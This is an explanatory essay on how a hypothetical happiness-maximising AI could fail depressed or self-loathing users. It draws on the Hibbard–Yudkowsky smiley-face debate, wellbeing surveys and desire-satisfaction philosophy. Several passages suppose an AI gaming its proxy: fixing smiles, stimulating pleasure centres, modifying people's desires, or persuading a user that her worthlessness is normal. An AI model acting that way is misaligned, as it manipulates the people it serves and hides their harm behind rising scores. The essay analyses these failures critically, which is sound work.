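# Would an AI That Optimises Happiness Accept Depression and Self-Loathing? How Wellbeing Measures Fail and Can Be Gamed

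## What would an AI that optimises happiness be optimising?

A happiness maximiser is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) whose goal is to make people as happy as possible. Writers on AI have discussed the idea since the early 2000s, mostly as an example of a goal that sounds kind but could go badly wrong. Such a system has to use some number to represent happiness, and that number can rise while some of the people measured remain depressed or keep hating themselves.

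Suppose a company runs a companion app with a thousand users. Every evening the app prompts each user to rate their mood from 0 to 10, and the software learns whatever behaviour raises the average. Over a year the average climbs from 6.1 to 6.8. One user, Ruth, tells the app every day from January to December that she is worthless, but the year still counts as a success because the average is the software's only measure.

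We can say that the system finds Ruth's condition acceptable, as long as we mean only that its objective leaves her condition uncorrected. The software need not have an opinion about Ruth, just as a thermostat set to 18 degrees has no opinion about people who would like 21. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, use "specification gaming" for a related failure, in which a system finds an unexpected way to maximise its objective that technically satisfies its instructions but violates the intentions behind them. In Ruth's case, the software may not have found any such trick, and its objective may simply have given it no reason to help her.

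### Smiling faces

Hibbard (2001) made an early proposal for such a machine in a computer-graphics column, *Super-intelligent Machines*. He argued that rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics would not make a very intelligent machine safe, because laws are ambiguous and he feared the machine would look for loopholes like a lawyer. He proposed giving machines emotions instead, above all an unconditional love for humans. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines had learned into more powerful ones as their basic values, so that human happiness reinforced a behaviour and unhappiness discouraged it. The machines would also learn to predict future happiness, and Hibbard allowed for other quantities such as health and wealth.

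Hibbard himself warned that if the machine's values were reduced to a single number, such as average human happiness, they might reward behaviour that caused the deaths of unhappy people. His preferred model was a mother, who values each of her children and puts her energy where they need it. Ruth lacks more or less this kind of care. But the column only describes a good carer and does not turn that description into anything a machine could compute.

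Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, criticised the proposal in a 2006 draft book chapter, asking whether a powerful machine with these values would end up tiling the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. He and Hibbard then debated the question on a mailing list. Hibbard (2006), in *Two draft papers*, answered that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser of human expressions more accurate than any human, and that tiny pictures would certainly not fool it. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Two draft papers*, replied that the problem applied to supervised learning in general, where a system learns a category from examples that people have labelled, and that a much larger network would not solve it.

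Yudkowsky later spelled out the argument in *Magical Categories* with a toy example. A machine learns from three pictures of smiles, labelled positive, and from pictures of frowns, cats, a boat and a car, labelled negative. Years later it encounters a molecular smiley face. One possible rule counts this as a smile and another does not, but both fit all the original examples. Which rule the machine applies depends on how it generalises, which may differ from how its makers would. He illustrates the point with a story, which he admits may be a legend, about a neural network that seemed to have learned to spot camouflaged tanks. The photographs with tanks happened to have been taken on cloudy days, and the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones.

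It is a good argument, though Hibbard could reasonably say that better training examples would shrink the gap. Yudkowsky makes another objection in the same essay that does not depend on the gap. Even if the machine had exactly the right concept of a smile, he says, it would fix people's faces into permanent smiles once it was powerful enough. This matters for depression because miserable people smile too, so a machine with a perfect concept of a smile could still be unable to tell whether the person smiling was happy.

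Hibbard had by then revised the scheme. In his 2004 version, the machine's ability to recognise happiness would keep changing, and people's agreement would reinforce it. Yudkowsky thought that this only moved the target from smiles to expressions of agreement. Hibbard eventually admitted an error, but for a different reason. By 2008 he wanted machines to value people's long-term life satisfaction, and in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) concedes that such a machine would modify humans so that it could satisfy them more easily. He adds that this makes the smiley-face dispute moot. The concession matters more than the dispute because it describes a machine that could recognise satisfaction correctly and still fail by changing people.

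### Why the system needs a proxy

Bostrom (2014) explains in *Superintelligence* that a programmer cannot simply tell a machine to pursue happiness, because no programming language contains "happiness" as a basic term. Defining it in philosophical terms, such as enjoyment or human nature, does not help, because those words need definitions too, and the definitions must eventually end in mathematical operations and the contents of memory. Developers who train a system on data avoid writing the definition by hand, but they still have to choose the data and the score. Whatever they choose is a proxy, something measurable that the system optimises in place of what people want.

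Patching a proxy for happiness tends to produce another proxy. In a discussion of Bostrom's book published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a machine told to make people smile paralyses their facial muscles. If it is told not to touch the muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If it is told to make people happy, it puts electrodes in their pleasure centres. *Happiness maximizer*, a short wiki entry by Yudkowsky, describes how people in such an argument fall back from smiley faces to pleasure, then to happiness, then to "true happiness", and finally to "do what I mean". Each step makes it harder to say that one "just" has to program the goal in.

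Yudkowsky also objects to the goal itself, and this objection would stand even if someone found a perfect measure of happiness. In the essay *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* he writes that he values freedom, and that it matters to him whether people reached their state of mind by their own efforts or at the hands of a hidden puppet master. The problem with Ruth arises earlier, when somebody chooses which number to optimise.

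Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop reflecting what it was meant to measure once it becomes a target. A nightly mood rating may be a decent guide to how a thousand people are doing while nobody is trying to raise it, but the software in the example does nothing except try to raise it.

### Mood, satisfaction, depression and self-loathing

Wellbeing is how well a person's life is going for that person. Philosophers disagree about what it consists of, and candidates include pleasure and the satisfaction of desires. Statisticians use a narrower concept, subjective wellbeing, which they can measure in a survey. *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), guidance for national statistics offices from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), treats it as one component of wellbeing, alongside others such as income, health and safety. Subjective wellbeing has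 three parts. Mood, or affect, is how good or bad a person feels at a time or over a short period. Life evaluation is a person's reflective assessment of their life, usually measured as life satisfaction, an overall judgement given as a number. Eudaimonia is a sense of living well, and includes meaning, competence and self-acceptance. In this scheme, what Ruth thinks of herself belongs mainly under eudaimonia. Mood and life-satisfaction scores may pick it up indirectly, but they were not designed to measure it.

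Depression is a clinical condition. The World Health Organization's overview *Depression* describes it as a low mood, or a loss of pleasure or interest in activities, with episodes that last most of the day, nearly every day, for at least two weeks. The WHO estimates that 280 million people had depression in 2019, including 5% of all adults. Anhedonia, the loss of interest or pleasure, is a core symptom in its own right, so a depressed person may feel flat and report no particular sadness.

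Ordinary sadness differs from depression mainly in how long it lasts and how much of life it takes over. The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), which contains the recommended survey questions, describes negative emotions as a normal and healthy part of life and treats their persistence as the sign of risk. So a happiness maximiser could also go wrong by trying to remove normal sadness. A score that counts every sad evening equally gives the software as much reason to cheer up someone on the night of a funeral as to help someone who has been sad for months.

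Self-loathing is a lasting hostile judgement of oneself, sometimes with a wish for one's life to go badly. It overlaps with depression, but each can occur without the other. The WHO says that people with depression may have feelings of low self-worth, so some may not. Someone can also despise herself for years while sleeping well, enjoying her food and looking forward to the weekend.

### What each measure records

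**Mood sampling.** The OECD's module on mood asks people to rate, from 0 to 10, how much of yesterday they felt happy, worried, calm or sad. Optional items cover feeling angry, joyful, tired and stressed, and whether they smiled or laughed a lot, so the smiles Hibbard discussed are a small part of official statistics. In a time-use diary, people can instead rate each activity from −3 (very unpleasant) to +3 (very pleasant) as soon afterwards as possible. The OECD regards these diaries as the gold standard for measuring experienced emotion in population surveys. An app that prompts users several times a day applies the same idea.

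Repeated sampling is good at capturing how a day felt, but none of the items just listed concerns what a person thinks of herself, and a single day's rating cannot show whether a feeling persists. The OECD also warns that its "yesterday" questions do not suit surveys of fewer than 2,000 people. The questions rely on averaging so that one respondent's unusual day has little effect on the total, but this means that a respondent whose every day is bad also has little effect on it.

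The standard question about life satisfaction is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" People answer from 0, not at all satisfied, to 10, completely satisfied. By 2023, close to 90% of OECD countries collected this data in national household surveys. The OECD's instructions specify that interviewers want a considered judgement, not the respondent's current emotional state, so the answer can fail to reflect how someone feels day to day. It also doesn't show what standard they applied. If Ruth believes she deserves very little, she may be quite satisfied with very little and answer 7.

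The same guidance does include a statement about self-regard, "In general, I feel very positive about myself", and people rate their agreement with it from 0 to 10. Survey designers may drop this item and one other from the eudaimonia list when space is short.

Clinicians and researchers use the nine-item Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9) to screen for depression and track its severity. People report how often in the past two weeks they have been bothered by nine problems, which Hong Kong's District Health Centre lists as little interest or pleasure, low mood, poor or excessive sleep, tiredness, changed appetite, feeling bad about oneself, poor concentration, slowed or restless movement, and thoughts of death or self-harm. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so totals range from 0 to 27. The self-regard item, in the wording held by the US National Institute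 on Drug Abuse (NIDA), covers feeling bad about yourself, feeling that you are a failure, and feeling that you have let yourself or your family down.

This questionnaire comes closer to capturing Ruth's complaint than the other measures here, but its total can still miss it. The trial protocol *A flexible module-based cognitive behavioral therapy for gaming disorder* gives the usual bands: 0–4 is no depression, 5–9 mild, 10–14 moderate, 15–19 moderately severe and 20–27 severe. If Ruth feels like a failure nearly every day and has no other symptom, she scores 3, which falls in the band for no depression. That may be correct, since self-loathing alone is not depression.

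An improved score can mislead in the same way. Suppose Ruth starts at 12, with 3 points each for sleep, tiredness and self-regard and 1 each for interest, mood and appetite. The app gets her to bed earlier. Her scores for sleep and tiredness fall to 1 each and appetite to 0, which brings her total to 7. She has moved from moderate to mild, and the 5-point drop matches the change that researchers have suggested is clinically relevant, according to another trial report, *Evaluation of the Teaching Recovery Techniques community-based intervention for unaccompanied refugee youth*. She is better, but she still feels like a failure as often as she did before.

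The same report gives the questionnaire a sensitivity of 0.71 to 0.87 for scores of 10 or more, so this cut-off misses 13 to 29 of every hundred people with major depression. The wording may also miss self-loathing, because the items measure how often a problem has bothered someone. A person who regards her own worthlessness as a plain fact might not say that it bothers her. Short versions omit self-regard. For example, the four-item PHQ-4, which the OECD recommends for surveys, has only two questions on depression and two on anxiety.

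**Ratings of a conversation.** A chatbot's developers can ask users for a score or a thumbs-up after a conversation, or pay other people to grade the transcript. These ratings are convenient for training because they are cheap and immediate, but they only record whether somebody liked the conversation. Ruth might give full marks to a chat in which the software warmly agreed with her about how badly she had behaved, and the rating would not show how she felt the next morning.

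*Happiness*, a section of the AI Safety Book, describes a more ambitious measure, a model that researchers trained on annotators' ratings of how pleasant written scenarios would be. The model scores touching a coin to the exposed prongs of a plugged-in charger at −6. The textbook calls such a model a wellbeing function and notes that those built so far work only in limited domains. Another limit applies to cases like Ruth's, because a function that has learned how annotators react to a described situation will presumably score a birthday party as pleasant, which will be wrong for a guest with anhedonia.

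### Missed, outweighed, reclassified

The example has so far left out what Ruth enters in the app each evening. There are three possibilities, each a different failure.

Ruth might honestly enter 7, because she has spent a pleasant hour chatting and feels all right. The app has no question about what she thinks of herself, so the measure has **missed** the bad state. It would do so even if Ruth were the only user.

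Or Ruth might enter 2. Her score then lowers the average, but other people's gains can **outweigh** it. Raising Ruth from 2 to 7 would add 0.005 to the average of a thousand users. Raising two contented users from 6 to 9 would add 0.006, and is probably much easier. Hibbard worried about a lethal version of this, in which average happiness rises because the unhappy have died. Yudkowsky similarly told Hibbard that once the machine can mass-produce smiley faces, their number outweighs any amount of human frowning. The OECD guards against part of this problem by recommending that statisticians publish the share of people with low scores next to the mean. Ruth would then appear in the figures, although the published share can also become a target.

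The last possibility is that Ruth enters 2 in January and 8 in December, and still believes that she is worthless. Over the year the app has persuaded her that this is simply what she is like, and that things are going well for someone like her. Her state has been **reclassified**, meaning that the standard has changed so that the state no longer counts as bad. Hibbard's 2012 admission describes the general form, in which a machine can change what satisfies people more easily than it can satisfy them. The company could get the same result by changing its own standard, if it decided that daily remarks about worthlessness are a normal way of talking and dropped them from its list of warning signs.

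The three problems need different repairs. A better question helps when the measure has missed something, and a question about self-regard would have shown what Ruth's 7 left out. It doesn't help her when she enters 2, because the software already has the information and ignoring it barely lowers the average. The designers would then have to change how they combine people's scores, for instance by giving more weight to whoever is worst off. Neither repair protects against reclassification. Software that can change how Ruth judges her life can also change how she answers the new question, and once her answers have improved, a rule that favours the worst off will direct help to somebody else.

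## Would a system that satisfies desires count depression and self-loathing as bad?

The nightly rating failed Ruth partly because the app could change her answers without changing anything else in her life. A company that noticed this might ask users what they want instead of how they feel. Whether Ruth gets the job she applied for is a fact about the world, and the app can't turn a rejection into an offer by soothing her. A respectable theory of wellbeing also supports this approach.

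The desire-satisfaction theory holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that her desires are satisfied. *Depression and the Problem of Absent Desires* (Tully, 2017) argues against the theory but notes that philosophers often treat it as the leading one. Part of its appeal is that it ties what is good for a person to what she cares about. *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood, 2019) cites Peter Railton's view that something can hardly be good for a person if it would leave him entirely unmoved. This idea fits awkwardly with depression, because almost anything may leave a severely depressed person unmoved.

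### The theory as a sum

Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, writes the simplest version of the theory as arithmetic. Only basic desires count, meaning desires for something for its own sake. Wanting to switch on a CD player in order to hear a band doesn't count, but wanting to hear the band does. Each satisfied desire adds its strength to the total and each frustrated desire subtracts its strength, so that at any moment

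wellbeing = total strength of satisfied desires − total strength of frustrated desires.

A desire is satisfied as soon as what a person wants comes true, whatever she feels about it and even if she never finds out. But she must still want it at that point, so fame that arrives after she has stopped caring about it adds nothing to her wellbeing.

Suppose every desire has a strength of 1. A healthy woman has ten desires, six satisfied and four frustrated, so she scores 6 − 4 = 2. A depressed man wants only the curtains to stay shut, the phone not to ring and the room to be warm. All three desires are satisfied, so he scores 3 and counts as better off than she does. Using proportions instead of totals makes the result worse, since she has 60% of what she wants and he has 100%.

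None of the philosophers in this debate is writing about software, so applying their arithmetic to an app is an extrapolation. A system built to maximise the sum could satisfy the woman's four frustrated desires, raising her score to 10, or remove them, raising it to 6. Satisfying a frustrated desire adds 2 points and removing one adds 1, so a system with limited resources does better by removing desires whenever that takes less than half the resources needed to satisfy them.

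An app that talks to a woman every evening could probably remove many of her unsatisfied desires. It might agree with her that her evening course is too hard, or that her old friend isn't going to ring. Some of this might even be good advice. Epicurus recommended giving up desires that are difficult to satisfy, and people often adapt their preferences to poor circumstances on their own. But a score based on satisfied desires rises just as much when she gives up a desire because she is becoming depressed as when she does so sensibly. In either case, a bad state no longer counts as bad, because the system judges her life by her own desires and those have changed.

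The software could also give people new desires that are easy to satisfy. In a case imagined by Derek Parfit and discussed by Heathwood, someone gives you an addictive drug and supplies it free for life. Every morning you wake with a very strong desire for another dose, and you take one at once. Neither the desire nor the dose is pleasant or painful, yet each morning adds another strong, satisfied desire to the total. An app that taught its users to want a nightly badge, and always awarded it, would raise the total in much the same way.

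A defender of the theory can point out that Heathwood's sum covers a whole life, so a depressed man's later losses also count. If treatment gave the man in the flat ten desires with eight satisfied, his score would rise from 3 to 6. But if it gave him the healthy woman's life, his score would fall to 2. The whole-life sum therefore favours treating people whose circumstances are good, and may favour leaving people depressed when their circumstances are poor.

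### When nothing is left to want

Removing people's desires sounds like something a manipulative machine would do, but depression may do it unaided. Tully builds his case against the theory on this possibility. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Severe depression is bad for the person who has it.
2. On the desire-satisfaction theory, only frustrated desires are bad for a person.
3. Some severely depressed people have no desires, and so no frustrated ones.
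4. The theory therefore implies that their state is not bad for them, which is false.

Tully considers the opening premise uncontroversial. He allows that depression can be useful, for instance as a sign that something has gone deeply wrong in someone's life, but he still thinks it is a terrible state to be in.

Someone might reject the second premise and say that the theory covers only what makes a life go well, while something else, such as pain, makes it go badly. Tully answers that a person could then be very well off and very badly off at once, all things considered, which hardly makes sense. The narrower theory would also still imply that nothing can benefit a person who wants nothing.

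The argument depends mostly on its third premise. Tully supports it by distinguishing motivational anhedonia, in which people feel little drive to do things they used to enjoy, from consummatory anhedonia, in which they get little pleasure from doing them. Some depressed people expect no enjoyment from an evening out and then enjoy it, and Tully thinks it is unclear whether they have lost a desire. He is more confident that people with both forms have lost one, because getting little pleasure from an activity reduces the motivation to do it. A man who gets nothing out of seeing his friends expects less from the next visit and is less inclined to go, and after enough visits like this he no longer wants to see them.

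The writer Andrew Solomon, whom Tully quotes, had always dreamed of publishing a novel. When his first came out, to good reviews, he didn't care. Later even lunch became an ordeal, because he would have to get the food out, put it on a plate, cut it up and chew it.

Tully takes an example of a complete loss of desire from Viktor Frankl, a psychiatrist who survived the Nazi camps. Frankl described prisoners who lay on their bunks and ignored roll call, meals and the washroom. Threats no longer frightened them, and they hardly seemed to feel punishments. Tully calls this complete conative collapse ("conative" means to do with wanting).

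For such a prisoner, there is nothing to add to the sum or subtract from it. Tully thinks the theory must even deny that his life can go well or badly, which would mean that freeing him would not benefit him and beating him would not harm him. One might accept something similar about patients in a persistent vegetative state, who have no conscious experience, but Frankl's prisoners were awake and aware of where they were. Tully calls the conclusion absurd, which seems right.

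A determined desire theorist can accept this conclusion anyway, and still say that the camp did these people a monstrous injustice by bringing them to that point. Tully admits that he has no decisive argument against her. But he notes that some philosophers also accept welfarism, the view that facts about wellbeing alone settle which actions are right. A desire theorist who is also a welfarist has to say that beating the prisoners is no longer wrong. A philosopher can avoid this by giving up welfarism, but a machine whose only objective is the sum can't, because its designers have built welfarism into it. A beating that frustrates no desire would not lower that sum.

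It is less clear how far Frankl's account supports the third premise. He describes what the prisoners did and failed to do, and Tully infers from their indifference that they wanted nothing. The inference is reasonable, but it rests on one observer's description of people in a concentration camp, and it doesn't show how often patients in a clinic reach the same state.

Spaid (2020) describes a less extreme case in his dissertation, *Desire Satisfaction Theories and the Problem of Depression*. He claims that people with clinical depression want almost nothing, and that almost all of their few remaining desires are satisfied. The theory then seems to imply that they are relatively well off. The man with the closed curtains is an example. He is a more worrying example for anyone running an app than Frankl's prisoner, because an engineer might investigate a user with no recorded desires, but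 a user who scores 3 looks like a success.

### Are the desires really gone?

In *Depression and the Good* (2023), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, a philosopher who has been depressed is baffled by the premise that depressed people have no desires. The philosopher grants that depression can take away any motivation to get out of bed, but disputes that this amounts to having none.

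Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being*, turns this into a systematic reply. He argues that depression often weakens people's motivation to act on their desires without removing the desires. His best evidence is the testimony of a father whose son was getting married. The father knew that the wedding would be emotional and that strong emotion was a trigger for him, so he had electroshock therapy to prepare, though he had always hated the idea. When the day came he couldn't get out of bed, and he said that it broke his heart.

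It would be perverse to say that this man hadn't really wanted to go. If he is typical, the score of 3 for the man in the flat was wrong. Suppose the man in the flat still wants seven things besides the curtains, the phone and the warm room, but can't bring himself to pursue them. Three satisfied desires minus seven unsatisfied ones gives him a score of −4, so the theory counts his depression as bad.

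The reply depends on rejecting the idea that a desire always motivates in proportion to its strength, and Mariqueo-Russell gives some independent reasons to reject it. When their will fails, people act on a weaker desire over a stronger one. Someone who wants to pay off a credit card but has forgotten about it isn't motivated to do it. During road rage, a trivial wish to shout at another driver motivates strongly for a minute or two. These are fair examples, and the reply probably deals with a large share of severe depression.

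It helps much less with software. Heathwood notes that economists have tended to define wants through choice, partly because choices can be observed and measured. An app that inferred desires from behaviour in this way would record that the father wanted to stay in bed and got what he wanted, even though the theory would count his state as bad.

The reply is harder to apply to some cases. Mariqueo-Russell discusses one from Spaid, about a fictional patient called Jane. Jane knows that she is depressed and that treatment would restore the desires and joys most people have. She refuses it because she believes that nothing is worth doing and sees no point in regaining the desire to live. Mariqueo-Russell suggests that someone like Jane may want to stay badly off, since a person who was merely indifferent would not actively refuse. That inference seems weak, because treatment involves appointments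 and effort, and a person who doesn't care about the result may refuse just to avoid them.

Mariqueo-Russell argues that depression harms people who truly want nothing in the same way death does, by depriving them of desires they could have formed and satisfied. He concedes that this makes them worse off than they might have been, but not badly off. He adds that a total loss of desire is too unusual to decide between theories, and that someone without desires seems better off than someone with many frustrated ones. Many readers will find that last comparison hard to accept about Frankl's prisoners.

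### Looking elsewhere for desires

If a depressed person's present desires are too few to explain what is wrong, a desire theorist can look for other desires to count. She might say that the person still wants to want things. Many people with milder depression do, and it pains them that they can't. Tully replies that animals and small children can also become depressed. If mistreatment reduced an animal to the condition of Frankl's prisoners, that would be bad for the animal, although it presumably has no desires about its own desires.

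On Railton's theory, what is good for someone is what her ideal adviser would want her to want. The adviser is the same person with full information and no faults of reasoning. The adviser of a prisoner in a camp might know that the war was almost over and that the prisoner's family was alive, and so might want him to be free. Tully objects that facts and logic can correct and organise existing desires but, on a broadly Humean view, cannot create new ones from nothing, so the adviser of a man who wants nothing would want nothing either. Spaid's patients do have a few desires, such as for closed curtains and a silent phone, but an adviser might not be able to derive many others from these.

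Counting past desires as well would add to the prisoner's unmet desires, since he used to want to be with his family. Tully thinks this would count far too many desires. He liked bad pop music in the mid-1990s, but hearing it now would do him no good. Likewise, a man who once dreamed of being an astronaut but no longer cares isn't harmed by never becoming one.

Both of these are desires that people outgrow, and it is at least arguable that losing a desire through illness is different. The difficulty is to say why without going in a circle. A desire theorist can't reply that the illness made the person worse off, because this is what the theory was supposed to explain. (Whether a carer should act on someone's earlier wishes is a separate question, about autonomy.)

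Perhaps, then, depressed people still have their desires, but depression masks them. They are still disposed to enjoy or pursue things, but depression prevents them from doing so. The obvious evidence is that most of people's old desires return when they recover. Tully doubts that this evidence is so clear, because some desires never return, and recovery can be slow enough for people to rebuild many others from scratch.

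Tully also asks whether satisfying a masked desire does anyone any good. Suppose depression has masked a man's desire for lasagne, his favourite food. A friend makes it to cheer him up. The man can taste the cheese and the tomato, but he gets no pleasure from them. Tully doesn't see how the lasagne is better for him than any equally nutritious pasta, or how the man would lose anything if the friend had to work late and didn't cook.

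Mariqueo-Russell answers that the man probably wants to enjoy lasagne, so serving him lasagne he doesn't enjoy fails to satisfy his desire. That sounds right about food, but it is less convincing about freedom, which a prisoner might want whether or not he enjoyed it.

In *Well-Being, Depression, and Desire*, Yu (2025) defends masked desires directly and argues that their frustration is bad for the depressed person. Tully could also reply that if brain damage has destroyed whatever a disposition depended on, no disposition is left to mask, just as a vase may stop being fragile if its microstructure changes. People with such damage would still seem to be badly off.

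Even if Yu is right, masked desires would be of little use as data. By definition, the person can't detect them through introspection and they don't affect what she does, so they won't show up in a questionnaire or a log of her behaviour. Somebody would have to tell the software what she would want if she were well.

### Attraction and aversion

Heathwood deals with Parfit's addict by restricting which desires count, using a distinction between two senses of "want". In the behavioural sense, people want whatever they are disposed to try to bring about. In the other sense, they are genuinely attracted to something, meaning that it appeals to them and they feel some enthusiasm for it. He borrows an example from Justin Gosling, who longs to go for a walk but spends the afternoon with a gloomy friend out of duty. Gosling wanted most to visit the friend in the behavioural sense, but only the walk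 attracted him. Heathwood counts only genuine attraction towards wellbeing, so an addict who takes his dose without enthusiasm gains nothing from it, and neither would users who collect a badge out of habit.

The restriction is a problem for depression, however, because anhedonia more or less takes away genuine attraction. Mariqueo-Russell objects that people with mild anhedonia may go on pursuing things without much excitement, and that success surely benefits them at least sometimes. Heathwood himself accepts that nothing could benefit a being to whom nothing appeals. His example is an imaginary chess player that, like a chess computer, tries to win but doesn't mind losing. He doesn't apply the point to depressed people, but his theory seems to require it for Frankl's prisoners. A designer who adopted the restriction would stop the app from inflating scores with joyless habits, but would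 also make some depressed users harder for the app to detect.

Appealing to aversions is a better way to repair the theory. Yu argues that the problem of absent desires arises only in affectless depression, in which the person has no feelings at all. Presumably this is because someone who feels wretched normally wants the feeling to stop. Tiberius and DeYoung (2022), in *Pain, Depression, and Goal-Fulfillment Theories of Ill-Being*, make aversion central to the related view that wellbeing consists in fulfilling one's goals. On their account, pain and nausea are bad because people are averse to them. They agree that a person with no goals or desires is a harder case, but think a theory informed by psychology can still explain it.

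Desire theorists have also begun to ask what the opposite of a satisfied desire is, the subject of *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists* (Heathwood, 2022). The obvious candidate is a frustrated desire, and another is getting something one hates. *A Hedonic Subjectivism* (Pallies, 2025) illustrates the difference with cats. If you hate cats, not having one is good for you under one proposal, while under a newer one, having a cat is bad for you.

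The newer proposal changes the result for the man in the flat. Suppose he hates how he feels with a strength of 5. His three satisfied desires now leave him with a score of 3 − 5 = −2, so the theory counts his state as bad without relying on hidden wishes. But his score would return to 3 if the misery went away or if it stayed and he stopped minding it. A system that maximised the sum would have equal reason to bring about either outcome.

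### Wanting to fare badly

Self-loathing changes a sum of desires only if it affects what the person wants. If Ruth thinks she is worthless and has no wish to think otherwise, her opinion of herself leaves the total unchanged. In practice, it may well lead her to want particular bad things to happen to her, or to want her life as a whole to go badly, whatever that involves. The theory treats these two kinds of desire quite differently.

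Suppose Ruth has a desire of strength 4 for her manager to pass her over for promotion, and a desire of strength 3 for the more interesting work that comes with the new post. She scores 4 − 3 = 1 if the manager passes her over and 3 − 4 = −1 if she gets the promotion. This involves no paradox, and an app that maximised the sum would help her stay in her current post.

Heathwood's 2005 paper discusses a man who feels so guilty about past crimes that he takes an arduous, boring and insignificant job to punish himself. Heathwood argues that getting the job satisfies one of his desires but frustrates many others. Being bored means wanting to do something else, so every working day is full of frustrated desires. The job lowers the man's net desire satisfaction, so the theory correctly implies that it was bad for him.

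This works as long as the man has plenty of ordinary desires for the job to frustrate, but depression may have removed them. If he has lost most of his other desires and hardly minds being bored, little outweighs his desire to be punished, and the punishment counts as a gain. Mariqueo-Russell adds that self-destructive desires sometimes motivate depressed people more than the real strength of those desires would justify. Software that measured the strength of a desire by how hard someone pursued it would then overrate these desires.

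A general wish to be badly off can lead to a contradiction. Fred Feldman published a version of this problem in 2004, and Skow (2009), in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, works through the numbers. In the example, someone wants a cold beer, salty peanuts and warm weather, but has so little of what he wants that these desires together contribute −6 to his wellbeing. He also wants, with a strength of 10, to have a negative level of wellbeing. If that wish is satisfied, his wellbeing is 10 − 6 = 4, which is positive, so the wish isn't satisfied after all. If it is frustrated, his wellbeing is −10 − 6 = −16, which is negative, so the wish is satisfied. A program that recalculated his score step by step would alternate between 4 and −16 indefinitely.

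The contradiction doesn't always arise. If his other desires came to −15, the satisfied wish would bring him up to −5, which is still negative, as he wanted. Heathwood's guilty man is in this position. If his other desires came to 15, frustrating the wish would leave him at 5, which is also consistent. The contradiction arises when his other desires come to between −10 and 10, so the paradox affects people whose lives are going moderately well or badly compared with the strength of the wish.

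Ben Bradley has argued that pleasure and belief can produce the same paradox, and that no defence of the affected theories entirely succeeds. To see how belief could do this, suppose that true beliefs are good for people, and that Ruth, whose wellbeing is otherwise −6, believes her life is going badly. Her belief is true. If a true belief of this importance adds 10, her wellbeing rises to 4, which makes the belief false. She then loses the 10 points and returns to −6, which makes the belief true again. So a designer can't be sure of avoiding the paradox just by leaving desires out of the objective.

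### Could anyone really want that?

One response is that nobody can have such a desire. Heathwood points out that similar paradoxes arise without assuming any theory of wellbeing. Someone whose only desire is that none of his desires be satisfied has a desire that is satisfied if and only if it isn't. Everyone has to deal with that case, and one way is to conclude that nobody can have the desire, however sincerely they claim to.

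Skow gives this response its best defence before rejecting it. Suppose that to desire something is to be disposed to act to bring about certain possible situations and not others. If a supposed desire gives no consistent way to divide the possibilities into wanted and unwanted ones, it isn't a desire. On this view, a person who claims to want to be badly off must want something else, perhaps that none of his ordinary desires be satisfied.

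Skow then describes a man in a bar, full of self-loathing, who has studied some philosophy. The man says he understands the concept of wellbeing, doesn't know which theory of it is correct, and wants his own wellbeing to be negative. He doesn't want this as a punishment for anything. Skow says it takes some straining to tell him that he is mistaken about what he wants.

The denial also has an odd consequence. Suppose a man is eating peanuts, which he wants with a strength of 20, and he also wants to be badly off with a strength of 10. His wellbeing is 10, and there is no contradiction. But his desire for peanuts weakens as he eats, and when its strength falls below 10, the contradiction appears. The denial therefore implies that he would have to stop wanting to be badly off at that moment, even though he would notice only that his appetite was fading.

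A case with two people is even harder to rule out. Suppose A's only desire is that B be well off, and B's only desire is that A be badly off. If A is well off, then A's desire is satisfied, so B is well off. But then B's desire is satisfied too, so A is badly off. If A is badly off, similar reasoning leads to the conclusion that A is well off. Few people would deny that two people could have these desires.

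Bradley rejects the claim that nobody can want to be badly off, because the only reason to accept it comes from the desire-satisfaction theory, which is the theory under attack. A hedonist, who thinks that wellbeing consists only of pleasure and the absence of suffering, sees nothing incoherent in wanting to be badly off. Skow is less sure that this counts against the claim, since he doubts that we can decide which desires are possible without assuming some theory of wellbeing.

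An app that followed the denial would also have a practical problem. Suppose Ruth's ordinary desires have a total strength of 6 and are all frustrated. She says she wants to be badly off, and the app translates this into a desire of strength 10 that none of her ordinary desires be satisfied, which removes the contradiction. Leaving all her ordinary desires frustrated scores 10 − 6 = 4, while satisfying them all scores 6 − 10 = −4, so the app would do best by keeping Ruth's life as it is.

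### Satisfying a desire by degrees

Skow's own solution takes the man in the bar at his word. It allows satisfaction to come in degrees, from 1 for a completely satisfied desire down to −1 for a completely frustrated one, and multiplies the strength of each desire by its degree. The lower someone's wellbeing is, the more it satisfies a wish to be badly off. To keep the calculation simple, Skow assumes that wellbeing at a moment, W, can't go above some maximum M or below −M, and that the wish is satisfied to degree −W/M. For the man whose other desires contribute −6, this gives

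W = −6 + 10 × (−W/M), and therefore W = −6M/(M + 10).

If M is 20, his wellbeing is −4. The wish to be badly off is satisfied to degree 0.2 and contributes 2 points, which is not enough to lift him above zero. The contradiction disappears because the wish now becomes gradually less satisfied as his wellbeing rises, so the two sides of the equation must be equal at some level of wellbeing. Skow shows that the solution works without the straight line or the limits on wellbeing, as long as the degree of satisfaction changes continuously.

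It does have other limits. On this reply, nobody could have a sharp version of the wish, which any negative level of wellbeing would satisfy completely and any other level would not satisfy at all. Skow doubts that people can tell by reflection whether their wishes are sharp in this way. He also has no general account of degrees of satisfaction. If a runner wants to finish a marathon in three hours and takes 3:01, he suspects that her desire is partly satisfied, but he can't say how much. Still, this is probably the best reply, because it doesn't require anyone to be wrong about what they want.

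Under this version of the theory, someone like Ruth usually counts as badly off when her other desires are frustrated, but not if depression has left her with no other desires. On Skow's account, a person whose only desire is to be badly off has a wellbeing of exactly 0, so her condition counts as neutral in the sum.

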